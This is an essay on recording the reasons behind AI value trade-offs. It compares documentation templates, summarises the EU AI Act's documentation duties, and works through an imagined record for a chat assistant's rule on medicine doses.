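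A model has a much harder task when it sees only the decision. For *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 100 software decisions from the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub, where people had discussed a problem, chosen a solution and given their reasons. They showed five language models only the problem and the solution, and asked for the reasons. The discussions were more recent than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized them.

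One case concerned OpenZiti, a secure networking program that was exposed to attack because users had to open parts of it to the internet. Someone proposed letting its components find each other through a separate server. One human argument was that an attacker who broke into that server would not gain control of the rest. A model had to come up with this argument given only the problem and the proposal.

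About a quarter of the arguments the models gave matched those of the human experts. The others may still have been good, since experts on a forum don't list every advantage of a solution. But a good argument that the experts never gave isn't evidence of what persuaded them. Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2023 or so, and current ones would probably write better arguments. But even a model that listed every possible reason for the medicine rule couldn't tell from the rule which one the staff had.

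Developers should therefore use models to draft the records from transcripts of discussions, soon after each meeting, while the participants can still correct them. This would remove much of the work that kept earlier teams from writing records. The drafts can capture only reasons that people said aloud, though, and some people may be less willing to mention lawsuits if they know software is transcribing the meeting.

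### A justification or a history?

The inventors of QOC described a QOC analysis as something designers construct alongside the product, and never meant it to produce a history. The table for the medicine case contains the argument for the leaflet answer as the staff understood it at the end. It doesn't show who objected, in what order people thought of the criteria, or whether they had chosen the answer before thinking of any.

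For many purposes, a tidy justification is better than a history. An editor deciding whether to keep the rule on medicines needs the strongest arguments for and against it, including any better argument for the rule that someone thought of after it was adopted. The same editor could waste days reading transcripts of people changing their minds. Fischer and colleagues think a complete account of designers' reasoning is neither possible nor desirable, and they expect people to reconstruct some of it later.

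Rittel and Webber argued that nobody can show that a solution to a wicked problem is correct. If the same is true of a value trade-off, people have more reason to ask whether the developers made it honestly, with the right evidence and after hearing from those it affects. Readers can't answer those questions from a justification written afterward, however good its arguments are.

Whether a justification is enough depends on what the reader wants to know. A pharmacist who thinks the leaflet answer is a bad rule can attack the published argument without knowing how the staff arrived at it, and an editor can revise the rule without knowing this either. But an auditor often wants to know what the developer did, such as whether it considered the risk of overdose before releasing the assistant, whether it ignored a warning, or who made the decision. The auditor needs dated evidence from the time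 to answer these questions.

Suppose the company limited the medicine answer in March because it feared lawsuits, and in June its staff wrote a QOC table that justified the limit by the danger of overdoses. The argument in the table might be sound. But if a court ruled in September that AI companies were not liable for accurate medical information, the company might drop the limit even though the danger of overdoses had not changed, which would surprise an auditor who had relied on the table. The staff could have avoided misleading anyone by dating the table and noting that the original reason was different.

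An auditor can't recover this kind of history by testing the assistant. Winecoff and Bogen make the same point about audits of how an organization governs its systems. They recommend documenting the process during development, because people forget details and reconstructing them later is slow and prone to error. This advice is compatible with Fischer and colleagues' acceptance of reconstruction, because people can reconstruct a good argument for a rule at any time, even though they may not be able to recover what they knew when they wrote it.

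Even a complete transcript records only what people said to colleagues. Someone who was worried about lawsuits may have talked only about patients. As with a model's chain of thought, the reasons people state may not be the ones that determined the result. Emails, test reports and earlier drafts can help an auditor check the account, if the company kept them.

Developers can keep both a short justification and a full history. Buckingham Shum and colleagues (2005) also used IBIS maps as an index to video recordings of meetings. With a similar map of the medicine discussion, an editor could read the arguments in a few minutes, and an auditor could go straight to the point in the recording where someone first mentioned lawsuits.

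## What should a record of an AI value trade-off contain?

Researchers have proposed templates that would record most of what editors and auditors need, although the three compared here have no field for dissent. The EU requires some AI developers to document the rationale for their key design choices, but the public has no right to read those documents.

### Three existing templates

Reward Reports come closest to documenting a reward weight. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes them for systems that developers keep changing after release. A report's six sections cover basic details, goals, the people and institutions involved, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Designers explain why they included some measures in the reward and only monitor others. If they combine several terms into one objective, they also explain how they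 chose the scaling. The two teams that chose a weight of 0.6 would have had to give their different reasons in that explanation.

In the maintenance section of a Reward Report, designers set a schedule for revisiting the report and list events that should prompt an earlier review, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. They also record each change and the reason for it in a changelog. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) contrasts a Reward Report, which developers start before deployment and continue afterward, with a model card, which they write after the fact.

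*RAD-AI* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) extends two templates that software architects already use. Its AI decision record adds seven fields to an ordinary architecture decision record, the kind of document that da Silva and Gama's system drafts from meetings. In the paper's example, an imaginary public transport service chooses decision trees over a neural network for planning routes. The trees are worse at modeling sequences, but their predictions are easier to explain to the public. The record lists the rejected models and includes an instruction to retrain the chosen one if its average error exceeds 5.5 minutes for three days in a row. Retraining would update the model without requiring anyone to reconsider whether explainability was still worth the weaker sequence modeling, so a record of a value trade-off also needs a condition for reconsidering the decision.

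Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, focus on the justification. They propose that developers look for conflicts between values early, rank or weight the values, and then justify and document each trade-off. For the last step, they recommend six conditions from medical ethics. Developers should have a stronger justification for the value they favor, a realistic chance of achieving their purpose, and no morally preferable alternative. They should also infringe the other value as little as possible, minimize the negative effects, and treat everyone affected impartially.

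The leaflet answer might fail two of these conditions. If the leaflet already describes the effects of larger doses, leaving them out of the answer is unlikely to prevent an overdose. The staff also never considered adding the warning signs of an overdose and a poison center's phone number, which might be a better alternative. Sanderson and colleagues accept that developers will still apply the conditions differently, since one team may seek the greatest total benefit and another the greatest benefit for the worst-off. A record should therefore name the standard its writers used.

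| What a later reader needs | Reward Report | AI decision record | Sanderson and colleagues' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected options | Alternatives to the chosen approach | Alternative models | Morally preferable alternatives |
| Whose values | Stakeholders and their role | No field, though one covers bias | Impartial treatment of those affected |
| Why one value counts for more | How designers scaled the reward terms | No separate field | A stronger justification |
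| Evidence | Test results and their validity | Dataset | A realistic chance of success |
| Dissent | No field | No field | No condition |
| When to reopen the decision | Schedule and trigger events | Only when to retrain or replace the model | No condition |

Of the three, only Reward Reports have been tried with the designers of a real system. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The resulting report raised questions such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. Their account of this example doesn't mention any decision that Meta changed as a result.

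Larsen and Moghaddam applied their wider framework to AI platforms at Uber and Netflix, working from public documents. The framework captured fairness concerns only partially at both companies. Larsen and Moghaddam also asked six software architects how well it covered the documentation that the EU requires for high-risk systems. The average rating was 93%, compared with about 36% for the better of the two standard templates. These ratings show that the framework has a place for most of the required information, but they don't show how well people can fill it in. The architects said it only partly covered training methods, where much of the medicine trade-off would belong. Larsen and Moghaddam leave language models to future work, and Sanderson and colleagues report no trial on a real system.

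### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models. For high-risk systems, the required documentation listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page includes the key design choices and the rationale and assumptions behind them. Providers, the companies responsible for the systems, must also document what each system is designed to optimize for.

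The duty to document trade-offs covers only those in the technical solutions that a provider adopts to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A provider that accepted lower accuracy to make a system easier for people to oversee would have to document that decision. A provider that gave up some helpfulness to prevent overdoses would have to document it only if the decision was part of how it met one of those requirements.

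A general chat assistant is more likely to come under the rules for the model behind it. The list on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page also includes the rationale for key design choices and what the model is designed to optimize for, but doesn't mention trade-offs. If a model poses a systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm, the provider must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning. A regulator could reasonably treat a weight on helpfulness as a key design choice. But a provider could probably satisfy the wording with a general account of its training goals, without listing the options it rejected or what carers lost.

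| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale for key design choices | Required | Required |
| Trade-offs | Required only for technical solutions that meet the high-risk requirements | Not mentioned |
| Who may read the file | National authorities and notified bodies, which assess whether systems comply | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
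| Date the duty applies | December 2, 2027, for uses listed in Annex III; August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Larsen and Moghaddam wrote their paper with an August 2026 deadline in mind, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI has since postponed the high-risk rules. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the duty to keep this file.

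Providers must write the high-risk file before they put a system on the market and keep it up to date, though smaller companies may use a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. Providers of general-purpose models give companies that build on them a separate document about the model's capabilities and limitations, and give the public a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *Article 53* page. Providers of models with open licenses and public weights don't have to keep the technical file unless the model poses a systemic risk.

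So carers and pharmacists cannot use these rules to find out why an assistant withholds something. Regulators may also have difficulty, because a post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) points out that trade secrecy claims make the Act harder to enforce. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to challenge its reasons will have to publish more than the Act requires.

### A completed record

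The example record below is for the medicine case. It combines fields from the three templates, adds one for dissent, and keeps facts and values in separate fields. The developer, the people and the company's own evidence are imaginary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How should the assistant answer an adult who asks for a medicine's usual and maximum doses, and what happens above the maximum, without giving a reason? |
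| Status | Accepted March 12, 2026, by the head of model behavior, after a meeting with four staff, a company lawyer and an outside pharmacist |
| Options | Full answer; general remarks; leaflet answer; no answer |
| Values and whose they are | Carers want to give the medicine correctly (12 interviews). People at risk of overdose need protection (two emergency doctors spoke for them). Patients may want privacy (nobody asked them). The company wants to avoid lawsuits (its lawyer). |
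| Evidence | General remarks are often unsafe (*OpenSafeIntent*). The leaflets we checked say little about the effects of larger doses. |
| Untested assumptions | Leaving out those effects prevents some overdoses. Carers who get the leaflet answer will not look elsewhere. |
| Decision and reason | Leaflet answer. Death is irreversible, and most carers can finish the task without the missing facts. The fear of lawsuits supported this choice but did not decide it. |
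| What we gave up | Carers who have given a double dose will not learn what to expect. |
| Dissent | The pharmacist would include the effects, because worried carers will search for them anyway. |
| Reopen if | The answer sends at least 1 in 10 carers to less reliable sources; leaflets start to describe the effects; or no review has taken place by March 12, 2027. |
| Clause | Medicines, rule 4: "Give the leaflet's doses. Leave out the effects of larger doses." |
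| Weight | 0.45 on helpfulness, using helpfulness model H3 and harmlessness model S5. Above 0.5, the full answer wins. |
| Test | 60 dose requests. At least 57 answers must follow rule 4. |

The list of values shows an auditor that nobody at risk of an overdose took part, which a bare reference to "harmlessness" would hide.

The last three fields let an engineer find everything that has to change if the decision does. The file that holds the weight should also link back to every record that depends on it. The weight of 0.45 affects requests about fireworks and viruses as well as medicines, so without those links, someone who adjusts it for the medicine case could reverse a decision about something else.

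This is a long record for one rule. The note for a routine case, such as cough syrup, could simply link to it.

### When the evidence changes

Suppose that in September the company asks 400 carers to look up the doses of an invented medicine. It gives the full answer to half of them, chosen at random, and the leaflet answer to the rest. Afterward, 60 of the 200 carers with the leaflet answer go to online forums to find out what a larger dose would do, and most of them find wrong figures. Only 16 of the 200 with the full answer do the same. The leaflet answer therefore sends about 22 more carers in every 100 to worse sources, well above the record's limit of 1 in 10.

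| Field | What the staff do |
|---|---|
| Status | Change "accepted" to "under review" and keep the March version |
| Values and whose they are | Leave unchanged |
| Evidence | Add the study and note that it included only carers |
| Untested assumptions | Delete the one about carers not looking elsewhere; keep the one about overdoses |
| What we gave up | Add the carers who find wrong figures |
| Dissent | Note that the study supports the pharmacist's prediction |
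| Options | Add the leaflet answer with the warning signs of an overdose and a poison center's number |
| Clause | Review the second sentence of rule 4 |
| Weight | Keep 0.45 until they have corrected the scores |
| Test | Rewrite it if rule 4 changes |

The staff have learned that the leaflet answer is less safe than they thought, but nobody has changed their mind about how much helpfulness should count. An engineer could make the full answer win by raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.55. With the scores from the earlier example, it would then beat the leaflet answer by 0.675 to 0.635. However, this change would make helpfulness count for more in every request.

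The error is in the harmlessness score. Model S5 gave the leaflet answer 0.8 because it scored only the text, not what a worried carer would do next. If the staff revise the raters' instructions and retrain the model, the score might fall to 0.7. At the old weight of 0.45, the full answer would then win with a total of 0.625, against 0.61 for the leaflet answer.

The new option might do better than both. If it scored 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.75 for harmlessness, its total would be about 0.73, and the staff could adopt it without changing the weight. They would have to rewrite rule 4 and its test together, because the old test would fail every answer with warning signs. They should also recheck decisions on other subjects where the assistant gives limited answers, since a retrained harmlessness model may score those differently.

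The study can't show what people planning an overdose would do when the facts are missing. Some may also turn to forums, where they could find encouragement as well as wrong figures, or some may give up. The staff have to leave that assumption marked as untested and decide how cautious to be without knowing whether it is true.

### Objections to publishing reasons

People may use a published reason to get around a rule. Someone who reads that the staff were worried about carers who give a double dose can pretend to be such a carer. That person could also discover this by trying a few requests, so secrecy gives limited protection. The case for secrecy is much stronger for details of how a company detects misuse. A list of phrasings that made malicious requests look innocent would help anyone planning such a request. The company could publish the question, options, values, decision and dissent,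 and keep its test prompts and known weaknesses private. The pharmacist could still challenge the rule, and little of what was published would help someone evade it.

Lawsuits are a more difficult problem. A bereaved family's lawyer could quote the entry on what the company gave up as proof that it knew about the danger. But a company without a record would struggle to show that it had compared alternatives or consulted doctors. Sanderson and colleagues predict that systems built on shallow ethical assessments are unlikely to withstand legal challenges, but cite no cases. Whether a record helps or hurts a company in court probably depends on its contents, such as whether they show that the company reopened its decision after the September study or ignored the study.

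Giving the full record only to regulators reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* page, authorities and others who apply the AI Act must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. But a court may still be able to order the company itself to hand over the record. A company that wants honest records therefore has to accept some legal risk.

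Published reasons can also go out of date. Someone who read the March version after September would believe that carers had no reason to look elsewhere. A visible date, a status and a review deadline would warn readers, but someone still has to notice when the facts change. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, concede that Reward Reports, which Gilbert helped create, can't track a system's performance over time. They suggest sorting user feedback with standard measures and using it in regular updates. In the medicine case, a rise in complaints from carers might have prompted a review months before the study.

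Mehta and colleagues also describe how environmental impact statements, which US agencies have had to write since the 1970s, became justifications for the agencies' projects when they were supposed to hold agencies to account for the projects' effects. A rule that agencies respond formally to every public comment did help open up their decisions. By 2020, a single project could attract about 59,000 comments. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users couldn't answer each person, but it could group the comments and answer each distinct argument.

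A partly published record can be too vague to be useful. China requires companies to file descriptions of some of their algorithms. Mehta and colleagues cite two researchers who examined the published part of a filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site, and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what that part contained.

A developer could apply the same test to its own summary. Anyone could guess "We balance helpfulness and safety" without reading the record, but few people would guess that the developer went against a pharmacist's advice by leaving out the effects of larger doses, or that it would reconsider if 1 in 10 carers went to worse sources. If the developer can't publish details like these, it could let an independent auditor read the full record and confirm that it made the decision for the reasons it published.
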